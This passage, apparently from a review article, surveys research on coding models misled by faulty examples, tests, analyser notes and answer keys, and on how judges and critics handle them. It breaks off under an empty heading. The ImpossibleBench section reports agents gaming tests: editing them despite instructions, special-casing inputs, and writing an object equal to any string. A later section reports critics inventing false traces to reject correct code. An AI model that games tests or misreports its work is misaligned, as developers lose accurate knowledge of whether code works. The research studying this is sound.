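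The ten points that Lin and colleagues found and the 64 that Gadey and colleagues found for Code Llama measure different things. Lin and colleagues took their poisoned examples from existing vulnerable code and counted any weakness that the detector recognised. About four in ten programs were already insecure with clean examples, so there was less room for poisoned ones to make things worse. Gadey and colleagues wrote each snippet for its request and counted only the weakness that the snippet carried.

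When a prompt contains both a faulty example and a correct warning, models often follow the example. Even with the warning, Code Llama wrote the weakness into 60 programs, more than twice as many as with clean snippets alone. Lin and colleagues found larger gains in larger models and suggest that small ones follow instructions less well. In the later study, though, Qwen, the smallest model, benefited most. It is also the only general-purpose model of the three, which may matter more than size, but three models are too few to tell.

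### Tests written from faulty code

A good test suite could catch a copied fault if the tests are based on something other than the faulty code. But developers often ask a model to write tests for existing code. The code then serves as a reference for what the program should do, even if nobody has labelled it correct.

The Java function `StringUtils.equals` should return true when two pieces of text have the same contents, even if they are stored in different types of object. A buggy version returned false when comparing "abc" in a `String` with "abc" in a `StringBuilder`. A model given this version wrote a test asserting that the two are unequal. Such a test fails only once someone fixes the bug.

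Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They gave 318 Java methods with real bugs to eleven models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, and ran every test the models wrote on both the buggy and the fixed version. A test enshrines the bug if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and exposes the bug if the results are reversed.

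With the buggy code in the prompt, 3.8% of tests asserted the buggy behaviour and 3.0% exposed the bug. With the fixed code, 0.5% asserted the buggy behaviour and 8.5% exposed the bug. These percentages are small because most tests check behaviour that the bug doesn't affect. About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy version also passed on the fixed one. The table gives a better sense of scale by showing how many of the 318 methods received at least one test of each kind, averaged over the models.

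| Material in the prompt | Bug enshrined | Bug exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 62 | 45 |
| Neither the code nor a specification | 29 | 55 |
| Buggy code and a recovered specification | 61 | 52 |
| Recovered specification only | 48 | 73 |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for faults first | 66 | 54 |
| Specification only, recovered after looking for faults | 42 | 87 |

The second row is the condition closest to having no reference, since the model had to guess the method's behaviour from its signature and the surrounding class. Compared with that condition, showing the model the buggy code doubled the number of methods whose bug the tests enshrined and reduced the number whose bug they exposed. But many of the guessed tests were useless, since only 57% passed on either version of the code, compared with 81% of tests written from a recovered specification.

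To recover a specification, the model reads the buggy code and describes what the method is meant to do. The description then replaces the code in a new prompt. The code has to be removed, because when Zhao and colleagues left it beside the description, the models' tests treated almost as many bugs as correct behavior as they had before. The technique worked best when the model first looked for logical errors and missing safeguards, then described the method as it should be. This instruction helped little when the code stayed in the prompt. One drawback of the technique is that the share of tests failing on both versions of the code rose slightly, from about 16% to 18%.

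Gemini 2.5 Pro could often describe the correct behaviour of a buggy method, but it often failed to use that knowledge in its tests when it could see the code. Zhao and colleagues checked by hand the 318 specifications it recovered and found that 198 described the correct behaviour and 48 preserved the bug. When Gemini wrote tests directly from the code, they exposed the bug in 45 methods and treated the buggy behaviour as correct in 89. When it worked from its own specifications, the counts were 100 and 43. The request to look for faults can't explain this improvement by itself, because the counts were 50 and 90 when Gemini was given that request but could still see the code.

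The problem was worse in more capable models. Reasoning models treated the bug as correct behaviour in 4.6% of their tests, compared with 2.9% for non-reasoning models. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests when given fixed code also tended to write the most tests that treated the bug as correct when given buggy code. A model that reads code more accurately will also describe its faults more accurately, and it may take them for intended behaviour if it has no other source to check against.

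### When the model tests its own program

Coding agents often write a program and then its tests in the same conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis studied this practice in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), using five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They collected faulty Python programs that the models had written, left out those with obvious faults, and asked for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

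When the models were given both the description and the faulty code, their results were statistically indistinguishable from those with the code alone, which suggests that they largely disregarded the description. Even when asked to reason step by step or to check their tests afterwards, they scored about 13 points lower than with the description alone. Deliberately vague descriptions also worked better than a full description accompanied by the faulty code.

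The number of tests doesn't explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when checking its own work and 4,374 from the description, yet the larger set found fewer faults. In most conditions, the tests also ran a similar share of the program's lines. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others did, but they flagged it as wrong more often. This is probably because the other tests recorded the faulty output as correct, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not examine the expected answers directly.

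A detection rate of 25% is still low. Hiding the program removes one source of error, but a model that misunderstood a task while writing the program may misunderstand it again while writing the tests, even in a new conversation.

### Tests that contradict the specification

In those studies, the model wrote the tests. Usually, a coding agent gets its tests from the developer and has good reason to treat them as correct. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what agents do when such tests are wrong. It uses 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in large Python projects.

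Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in two ways. In the one-off version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, if the specification implies that `f(2)` is 4, the test requires 5. In the conflicting version, the suite requires both 4 and 5. They instructed the models to put the specification first and not to modify the tests. A correct program fails the altered suite, so they counted every pass as cheating.

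GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% of the conflicting tasks for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's newer models improved less.

On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. The programs there are much shorter, and the models had no tools in that setup, so they couldn't edit the test file. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

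Wording made an enormous difference on LiveCodeBench. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting version, all of which prohibited changes to the tests:

- Prompt A told the model to follow the specification and pass all tests.
- Prompt B told it only to follow the specification.
- Prompt C also asked it to point out flawed tests, and said that a correct program mattered more than passing them.
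- Prompt D told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape the code to pass.

GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of the time under prompts A and B, but under D, GPT-5 passed 1% of the time and o3 passed 33%. Passing under A is hardly disobedience, since that prompt contains incompatible instructions, but B doesn't include an instruction to pass the tests. The SWE-bench rates quoted earlier all come from a strict prompt similar to D. Switching to a prompt like B raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%, a much smaller effect than on LiveCodeBench.

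Letting models end the task by flagging it for a human helped more on these larger tasks. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and avoided most of that loss, but models could still use other tricks. Repeated attempts with feedback slightly raised the average rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks, from 33% to 38%.

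### Trusting a test and exploiting it

A model can pass a faulty test because it treats the test as correct or because it aims to pass either way. The cheating rate in *ImpossibleBench* counts both cases together, along with cases where the model rejected the test.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to change the MySQL code in Django, a web framework, to use the option `database` instead of the deprecated `db`. The altered test required `db` to take precedence when both were present. The model wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. A model that sincerely took the test as the better guide to what the developer wanted could have written the same thing. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up the excuse or misunderstood the task.

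GPT-5's solution to another Django task is much harder to defend. The tests required one value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created an object that compares equal to any string. The tests were clearly not meant to specify that behaviour.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead edited an altered test that contained a false claim about copying an object. It corrected the claim and added a comment explaining why. This broke the rule against editing tests, but the model followed the specification rather than the faulty test on how the program should behave. The benchmark counts this as cheating, along with GPT-5's trick.

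The conflicting tests give the better evidence of exploitation. No ordinary program returns both 4 and 5 for the same input, so a model can't pass these tests just by trusting them. It has to edit them or resort to a trick. Zhong and colleagues sorted the passes on conflicting SWE-bench tasks and found that more than 79% of those by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, which also included writing code that recognised a particular test, changed its answer from one call to the next, or redefined what "equal" meant.

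When a test has a single wrong answer, a model that passes it could be deferring to it honestly. OpenAI's models mostly special-cased these tests, writing programs that check for the test's exact situation and return the expected answer. That suggests exploitation. However, Claude Opus 4 classified the transcripts under instructions that every one was a successful cheating attempt, and it had no category for a model that took the test to be correct, so the classification could not have found much else.

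### Telling a model not to use the tests

Most tests are sound, and a model can learn a lot from them. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) studied how models respond when the prompt shows them tests but prohibits their use, so that an instruction conflicts with a mostly correct reference. They gave five models 148 hard Python tasks from BigCodeBench and showed them none, about half or all of the tests. The prompt said that these tests would be used for evaluation and, in some conditions, prohibited the model from using them to write its code. The table shows the share of tasks solved on the first attempt.

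| Model | No tests | Half shown | Half shown, use prohibited | All shown | All shown, use prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 37.8% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 41.2% | 40.5% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 39.9% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 29.7% | 31.1% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 27.0% | 37.2% | 37.8% |

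The prohibition had almost no effect on success. It kept Phi-4's programs much closer to those the model wrote without tests, but they passed just as often. GPT-5-nano's code showed no significant difference.

Much of the benefit of seeing the tests seems to come from models treating them as correct. One task asked for a program that reads data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, all five models treated a local file as an ordinary path such as `/home/user/data`. The tests used addresses that begin with `file://`, and the models that were given the tests did the same. As with the unstated conventions in SciCode, the tests contained a requirement that the description had left out. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found this kind of adjustment more often than any other, but they looked closely at only about 30 tasks, chosen because the results differed so much between conditions.

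The tests in the prompt were also used for grading, so the scores alone can't separate trust from exploitation. The conditions with half the tests shown are more informative, because a program also had to pass the hidden tests, and one that merely recognised the visible inputs would usually have failed them. All five models still did far better in these conditions than with no tests.

Copying from tests can also make a program fail. One task required the program to raise an error when a set of country data was missing. OpenCoder solved it when shown half of the tests. When shown all of them, it wrote a program that substituted an empty set of countries, like the one in a newly visible test, so the error never occurred and the program failed. This mistake looks more like imitation of retrieved code than cheating, since the substitution didn't help the program pass.

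## When critics and judges override the reference they were given

A reviewer could catch the faults that writers copy from bad examples and tests, but only if it doesn't rely on the same bad reference. An experiment could test this by giving a code critic a correct program and a reference solution with a planted error, labelling the reference "ground truth", and counting how often the critic still judges the program correct. No published study appears to have measured this override rate, or how a weaker label or sanitisation would change it.

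The closest evidence comes from two other tasks. When researchers gave models false reports from an analysis tool during security audits, the models often accepted them. In question answering, however, many judges did not apply the false answer keys they were given.

### False reports about real code

A static analyser examines a program without running it. It can check, for example, whether the program tests the length of an input before copying that input. Some security tools pass the analyser's findings to a language model, which classifies the code as vulnerable or not.

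In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when such findings are false. They had eleven model configurations from four vendors audit 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable and a fixed version, with different notes attached. A false assurance was a note claiming that the check missing from the vulnerable version was there. A false alarm was a note claiming that the check added by the fix was missing. Liu and Gao compared both with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a note being false from the effect of having a note at all.

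False assurances reduced DeepSeek's chat model's detection rate for real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points. They reduced the rate by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

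The DeepSeek model could read code well enough to check the analyser's notes. In a preliminary experiment on Python programs, none of its 337 claims about program structure was wrong. But when it audited C and C++ functions with the notes, it several times abandoned its own correct judgement to follow one. A note that raises an alarm probably prompts the model to search for one particular check, whereas a note that gives an assurance makes that search seem unnecessary.

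Instructions in the audit prompt didn't reliably help. The best one, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, produced an 18-point gain at first, but the gain didn't replicate on new functions. A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code in its own call, then audited the code while seeing which notes had been refuted. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and didn't lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

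A bare verdict also influences auditors, even though it contains no specific claim to check. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, told eight models that an earlier analysis had found a piece of code either safe or vulnerable. The choice of verdict had an average effect of 23.5% on the paper's measure of how readily a model flags code. It changed real detections and false positives by nearly equal amounts, so it affected how often the models flagged code without making them more accurate. They often switched to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. Liu and Gao's false alarms may have done less harm because each one pointed to a check that the model could look for.

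A misleading comment in the code can also sway a judge that has the real specification. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked older models such as GPT-4o to judge whether programs correctly carried out a task described in the prompt. Adding the comment "correct code" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect programs by 9 to 12 points in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. Comments that misdescribed the task lowered its accuracy on correct programs by 22 to 27 points, even though the prompt contained the true description.

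### Judges with the wrong answer key

The best evidence of judges overriding a reference comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones. They sampled 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (mostly "who" questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. The thirteen judges were three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models. The standard prompt called the reference the "gold target" and asked the judge to mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

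In this task, a judge should follow the key even when it believes the key is wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that facts change, so an up-to-date key will sometimes contradict what an older judge learned. A benchmark may also contain deliberately counterfactual answers.

One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original key is Shere Khan, and the swapped key is Bing Russell, an actor. Lee and colleagues also wrote one answer to match each key, which makes four pairings of answer and key. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o gave the correct verdict according to the key, across all NQ-Open questions.

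| Key | Answer to grade | Required verdict | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | 94.5% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | 98.5% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | 91.7% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | 26.8% |

The paper's main measure is the reference-polarity accuracy gap, or RPAG, which is the accuracy lost when the key is swapped:

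RPAG = ACC(original) − ACC(swapped)

Each accuracy is the average of two pairings. For GPT-4o, ACC(original) is (94.5 + 98.5) / 2 = 96.5, and ACC(swapped) is (91.7 + 26.8) / 2 = 59.25. The gap is 37.25 points, which the paper rounds to 37.3. A gap of zero means the judge applies the false key as accurately as the true one.

Almost all of GPT-4o's gap comes from the last row, where it rejected an answer that plainly matched the key. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges disregard the reference and rely on their own knowledge, but the third row doesn't fit that explanation well. A judge grading purely from memory would have accepted Shere Khan whatever the key was, but GPT-4o accepted it at most 8.3% of the time when the key was false. With the false key, it marked few answers correct, whether they matched the key or the truth, as though an answer had to agree with both.

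### Model size and reasoning

Lee and colleagues made the wrong keys in two ways. For a random swap, they took another answer of the same type from the same question set. One key gave the number of University of California campuses as 126, when there are 10. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake, such as that Iceland is made of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". Each cell below gives the RPAG for random swaps, then for plausible ones.

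| Question set | GPT-4o | Qwen-3-30B | Qwen-3-30B, thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 / 13.0 | 28.9 / 5.8 | 7.2 / 2.1 | 2.8 / 1.2 |
| SciQ | 48.7 / 22.0 | 49.3 / 19.1 | 13.8 / 3.5 | 2.3 / 1.3 |
| PopQA | 27.1 / 10.9 | 13.0 / 1.4 | 1.9 / −0.1 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 / 8.4 | 28.4 / 1.7 | 3.8 / −0.1 | 2.4 / 0.3 |

The paper reports substantial drops for all judges, but GPT-5's results contradict this, since its largest gap is 2.8 points. The paper also argues that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem.

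The second claim holds only for parameter count, and only in models that answer without reasoning first. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the gap did not shrink steadily with size. It was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 30.4 for the 32B model and 24.2 for the 72B model. But among the thinking models, the larger one did better on all four question sets. Its gap on SciQ was 13.8 points, compared with 40.0 for the 4B version. The gap also shrank with each generation of OpenAI's models, from 37.3 points on NQ-Open for GPT-4o to 27.2 for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for GPT-5.

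The two Qwen-3-30B models give the best evidence that reasoning helps, because they are the same size and from the same family. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which change mattered. GPT-5 is the newest judge in the study, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2026.

Thinking judges tended to accept an answer if it agreed with either the key or their own knowledge, whereas GPT-4o tended to require both. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the 30B thinking judge accepted 98.2% of the answers that matched the false key, but it also accepted 16.4% of the true answers, which it should have rejected. On SciQ, the 4B thinking judge accepted 76% of the true answers. RPAG combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so it doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict.

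That difference would matter on a benchmark with faulty keys, such as the original SciCode. A judge like GPT-4o would reject nearly everything on the affected problems. A lenient judge would accept correct solutions that the key excludes, but it would also accept wrong ones that match the key.

### What the judge already believes

Judges accepted a false key less often when the swapped-in answer was random than when it was plausible. The non-thinking models did especially badly on SciQ, which covers stable scientific facts. On FreshQA, judges accepted a false key more often when the fact in question changes quickly. They also accepted one less often when it named a celebrity than when it named someone obscure. A key saying that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man is likely to conflict with what a judge has learned about him, but a judge may have learned too little about an obscure person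 for a conflict to arise.

Lee and colleagues then tested the role of belief more directly. They took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key and used the judge's answer as the swapped key. The gap almost disappeared. This shows that the judges could grade against a swapped key, so the format alone didn't cause the earlier failures.

But the result suggests that judges don't always put their beliefs first. On these questions, the judge disagrees with the original key. If it always followed its beliefs, it would score worse with that key than with the swapped one, and the gap would be clearly negative instead of close to zero. Perhaps judges are less certain on questions where they disagree with the benchmark, and so defer more easily. Some of the disagreements are also slight. One question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state, and the two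 keys are "separationism" and "secularism".

### Changing the judge's prompt

Lee and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o follow the key by changing the prompt. The table again gives the RPAG for random and plausible swaps.

| Question set | Standard | Direct instruction | Worked examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 / 13.0 | 22.5 / 11.2 | 33.3 / 15.6 | 40.3 / 8.1 | 42.7 / 7.1 |
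| SciQ | 48.7 / 22.0 | 34.1 / 20.2 | 49.2 / 26.6 | 66.2 / 17.8 | 65.4 / 11.8 |
| PopQA | 27.1 / 10.9 | 18.5 / 10.4 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 15.7 / 2.3 | 16.7 / 2.0 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 / 8.4 | 21.5 / 7.4 | 28.4 / 9.2 | 35.0 / 2.1 | 39.6 / 1.9 |

The direct instruction warned GPT-4o that the key might differ from its own knowledge and told it to grade only by the key. This removed 30–40% of the gap for random swaps but did little for plausible ones. The worked examples helped less, even though they showed that answers matching false keys should count as correct.

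Chain-of-thought prompting, in which GPT-4o writes out its reasoning before the verdict, reduced the gap for plausible swaps on every question set but increased it for random swaps on every set except PopQA. Taking a majority vote over several such answers made little further difference for random swaps.

To see why reasoning could make things worse, Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which it had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge appealed to outside knowledge. In the *Jungle Book* case, it noted that the key was incorrect and rejected the answer for repeating the mistake. Its reasoning about Mowgli was sound, but its task was to grade by the key. The 50 cases come from runs where reasoning did harm, so they don't explain why it helped in others.

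It is also unclear why written reasoning hurt GPT-4o on most of the random swaps while the thinking Qwen models did so well on them. GPT-4o's reasoning was limited to five bullet points. The thinking models were trained to reason at greater length, which may have made them more likely to return to the instructions before answering.

Other wording made the gap larger. With a grading prompt published in 2023, GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ was 74.3 points, more than double the 34.1 points with the direct instruction. Lee and colleagues describe the failure as a fundamental limitation of model judges, but they tried the alternative prompts only on GPT-4o. GPT-5 with the standard prompt had a smaller gap than GPT-4o with any prompt, on every question set and for both kinds of swap.

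### How a reference can change most verdicts

In other experiments, references strongly influenced judges. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with and without a reference in three languages. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. Without one, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. In a sample that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

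This is compatible with the resistance that Lee and colleagues found, because the two studies make different comparisons. Kranti and Vajjala compare judging with and without a reference, so their flips include cases where the judge didn't know the answer and had nothing to override. RPAG compares true references with false ones, which Lee and colleagues chose to contradict what the judges knew.

A judge can depend heavily on an answer key when it lacks knowledge, yet override one that contradicts a firm belief. As an invented example, suppose a judge grades 100 wrong answers about minor historical figures. Without a key, it passes 80 of them because they sound reasonable. With a correct key, it passes only 10, which corrects 70 verdicts. The same judge could still reject a key that says Mowgli's enemy is Bing Russell, because it firmly believes the answer is Shere Khan.

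Judges clearly depend on the reference when grading questions about research data, because they can't work out the answers from general knowledge. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, many of which required statistics calculated from a collection of data. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it couldn't verify the statistics. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.557, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two smaller open-weight judges failed to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge that can't verify answers itself would have little basis for rejecting a false key.

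References also make judges agree more with each other. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), average agreement between pairs of 11 open models rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when they had a reference. This doesn't show that the judges became more accurate, because if they all deferred to the same faulty reference, they would agree even more and all be wrong.

A judge can also create its own reference by solving the problem first, then comparing the answers with its solution. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this made judges much better at spotting wrong answers when their own solution was right. But when a judge's solution was wrong, the judge could penalise correct answers for differing from it. For code, this would mean using the judge's prior knowledge of coding as the reference.

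### When a judge should override the key

Whether GPT-4o was wrong to reject Bing Russell depends on what it was asked to do. If the prompt tells a judge to grade only by the key, it should not override the key, even if its own answer is right. Otherwise, a benchmark built on new facts or an invented programming language would measure the judge's prior beliefs. If the task is to find errors, a reviewer should be willing to override the reference. The experts who audited SciCode overrode its reference answers, and a model reviewing the same answers would be useful only if it could do so too.

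The well-known coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP also had defects in their original reference solutions, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, which cites a report from EvalPlus, a 2023 project that expanded the benchmarks' tests. A judge told to treat those solutions as correct would have had to choose between the solution and the task description.

Some prompts leave that choice unclear. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce code from language-modelling research. Its judge prompt labels one program the "Golden Reference" and tells the judge to assess another program by comparing it with that one. But the prompt defines a completely correct program as one that is faithful to the specification, and it doesn't cover cases where the reference departs from the specification. In those cases, a judge could justify either failing a correct program because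 it differs from the reference or passing it because it follows the specification.

The audit instructions in *TestJack* (2026), a project that checks coding benchmarks for unreliable grading, make the specification "the oracle of record", meaning that it determines the right output. They treat a reference patch as a convenience, so a program that differs from the patch isn't defective if it satisfies the specification.

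This matters even when the reference is correct, because programmers can usually solve a task in several ways. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a similar problem with news summaries. Giving a judge the original article made its complaints about a summary more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the gain in precision. With only the reference summary, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected by chance and no better than the 0.565 it achieved with neither text. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. Kumar and colleagues didn't test reference programs, but a program that uses a different algorithm from the reference is much like a good summary with different wording.

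Overrides probably happen less often in ordinary grading than with swapped keys, since most ordinary keys don't contradict what the judge believes. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) includes a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the only error was an override. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference covered only who played the girl in the 2003 film. The judge accepted an answer about the characters in the story, which is a more obvious interpretation. This broke the grading rule, but the paper concedes that the answer is hard to fault. A sample of 30 is too small to give a useful override rate.

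### Critics with and without the reference

A critic without a reference has to rely on its own judgement, and often rejects good code as a result. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Individual models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones, so most models rejected correct code much more often than they missed bugs.

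Critics sometimes support false complaints with convincing evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a Qwen3.5 critic reviewing a solution to a programming-contest problem. The solution passed all ten tests, but the critic traced an example by hand and claimed that the program would output −1 instead of 3. The critic had skipped a line that reduces a counter at the end of each loop. When the model defending the solution pointed this out, the critic repeated the faulty calculation. Critics invented traces like this in 3.0–10.7% of their decisions on such problems, and in 65–85% of their rejections of correct code. If a critic like this overrode a correct reference, its mistake would look like the result of a careful check.

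Correct references can make critics much more useful. For *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a critic, Gemma 4 31B, explain the mistakes of smaller models acting as airline and retail agents, then trained the smaller models on its explanations. The critic could see the correct actions, the user's situation and the evaluation criteria in one version, but none of these in the other. The table shows the share of tasks each smaller model solved after training when the critic had detailed instructions.

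| Trained model | Critic had privileged information | Critic did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 52.1% | 44.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 60.3% | 57.7% |

The average loss without the privileged information was 7.5 points. Detailed instructions couldn't replace it, since all three models did better with minimal instructions and all of the information than with detailed instructions and none of it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the critic gained or lost the correct actions and the evaluation criteria together. It also measures the critiques by their effect on training, not by whether a writer acts on them while working on code.

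Other projects give critics references for similar reasons. *ExComm* (2026) gives its critic of AI agents a correct solution because the critic can otherwise misjudge steps that depend on missing information, such as web search results. In *Trust the Critic More* (2026), a critic that predicts how well a model will do on mathematical proofs made smaller errors when it had a reference proof.

None of these projects tested a wrong reference. Zeng and colleagues' design would need a third version, in which some of the "correct" actions were false, to show whether the critic would notice the errors or teach them to the smaller models. References help critics that lack information, which suggests that a false one could do a lot of harm, since such a critic would have little to check it against.

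A correct reference can also distract a critic from the work it is reviewing. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) uses a critic to locate the first mistake in a student model's mathematical solution. The prompt puts the student's work before the reference solution and repeats the instruction to quote only the student, to stop the critic quoting the reference. It also states that the student's final answer is wrong and the reference is correct, so the critic has no reason to question either claim.

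Withholding information can make a review more independent. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then asked models to find them with or without the original requirements. Without the requirements, F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right, rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two Gemini 2.5 reviewers and fell by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance, and the pattern depends on how failed sessions are counted. The results are weak evidence that requirements make reviews less accurate, and a reviewer without them can't tell whether the code does what the developer asked for.

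*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a code review system from Alibaba, instead withholds project context from its second reviewer. One agent explores the project and comments on a proposed change. The second reviewer checks each comment against only the changed lines and removes any that those lines contradict. It can't see what the first agent found elsewhere in the project, so it is less likely to adopt that agent's mistakes. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system scored 25.1% on a benchmark of expert review comments, compared with 11.6% for the same model in Claude Code. The system also chooses files and searches the project differently from Claude Code, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restricted reviewer contributed.

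## Whether recognising an error changes the code

A model can judge guidance to be wrong and still follow it when writing code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, could often describe what a buggy Java method should do, yet when it could see the code, it wrote tests that treated the bug as correct. Noticing an error helps only if the model writing the code acts on it, even when a separate critic finds the error.

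### Following a wrong diagnosis

Jaiswal and colleagues tried to measure this gap with their 538 Python repair problems. Each wrong diagnosis attributed the bug to a part of the program that wasn't causing it and included an instruction to change that part. The table shows how many programs passed every test with each kind of diagnosis.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Passed only with correct | Passed only with wrong |
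|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 (96%) | 459 (85%) | 68 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 (90%) | 323 (60%) | 175 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 (90%) | 353 (66%) | 147 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 466 (87%) | 302 (56%) | 187 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 397 (74%) | 313 (58%) | 118 | 34 |

The last two columns feed McNemar's test, which ignores problems that came out the same way under both diagnoses. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is

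χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For GLM-5 this gives (187 − 23)² / (187 + 23), or about 128. The paper reports 117.6, and its other values also don't match the counts, but all are far above the 10.8 needed for p < 0.001. The difference between the two conditions is real, but it can't establish obedience, because some of it may come from bugs that a model couldn't have found without the correct diagnosis.

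Jaiswal and colleagues tested in a separate call whether the models recognised the error. They gave each model the problem, the buggy program and the wrong diagnosis again, and asked for a one-word answer on whether the diagnosis identified the root cause. They report that the models "overwhelmingly" answered that it did not, but they show the rates for each model only in a chart. They conclude that models recognise that the instruction is wrong and follow it anyway.

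The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the models classified only wrong diagnoses. A model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored perfectly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that some models do frequently judge correct programs to be faulty when reviewing code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

The model also has to judge the diagnosis in the classification call but not in the repair call. It may spot a wrong diagnosis when asked, yet never consider whether the diagnosis is right while writing a fix. To show that awareness fails to change the code, the researchers would have needed the model to assess the diagnosis first and then write the repair in the same conversation.

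The wrong diagnoses were also more like orders than references. They told the model which part of the program to change, in the voice of a confident senior developer, whereas documentation describes how a library works and leaves the model to decide what that means for its code. A model might follow an order it disagrees with, especially when the required output is code, which leaves little room for an objection. The correct diagnoses were more tentative, with phrases like "I noticed" and "I think", so the two conditions differed in tone as well as correctness.

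### What the failed repairs contain

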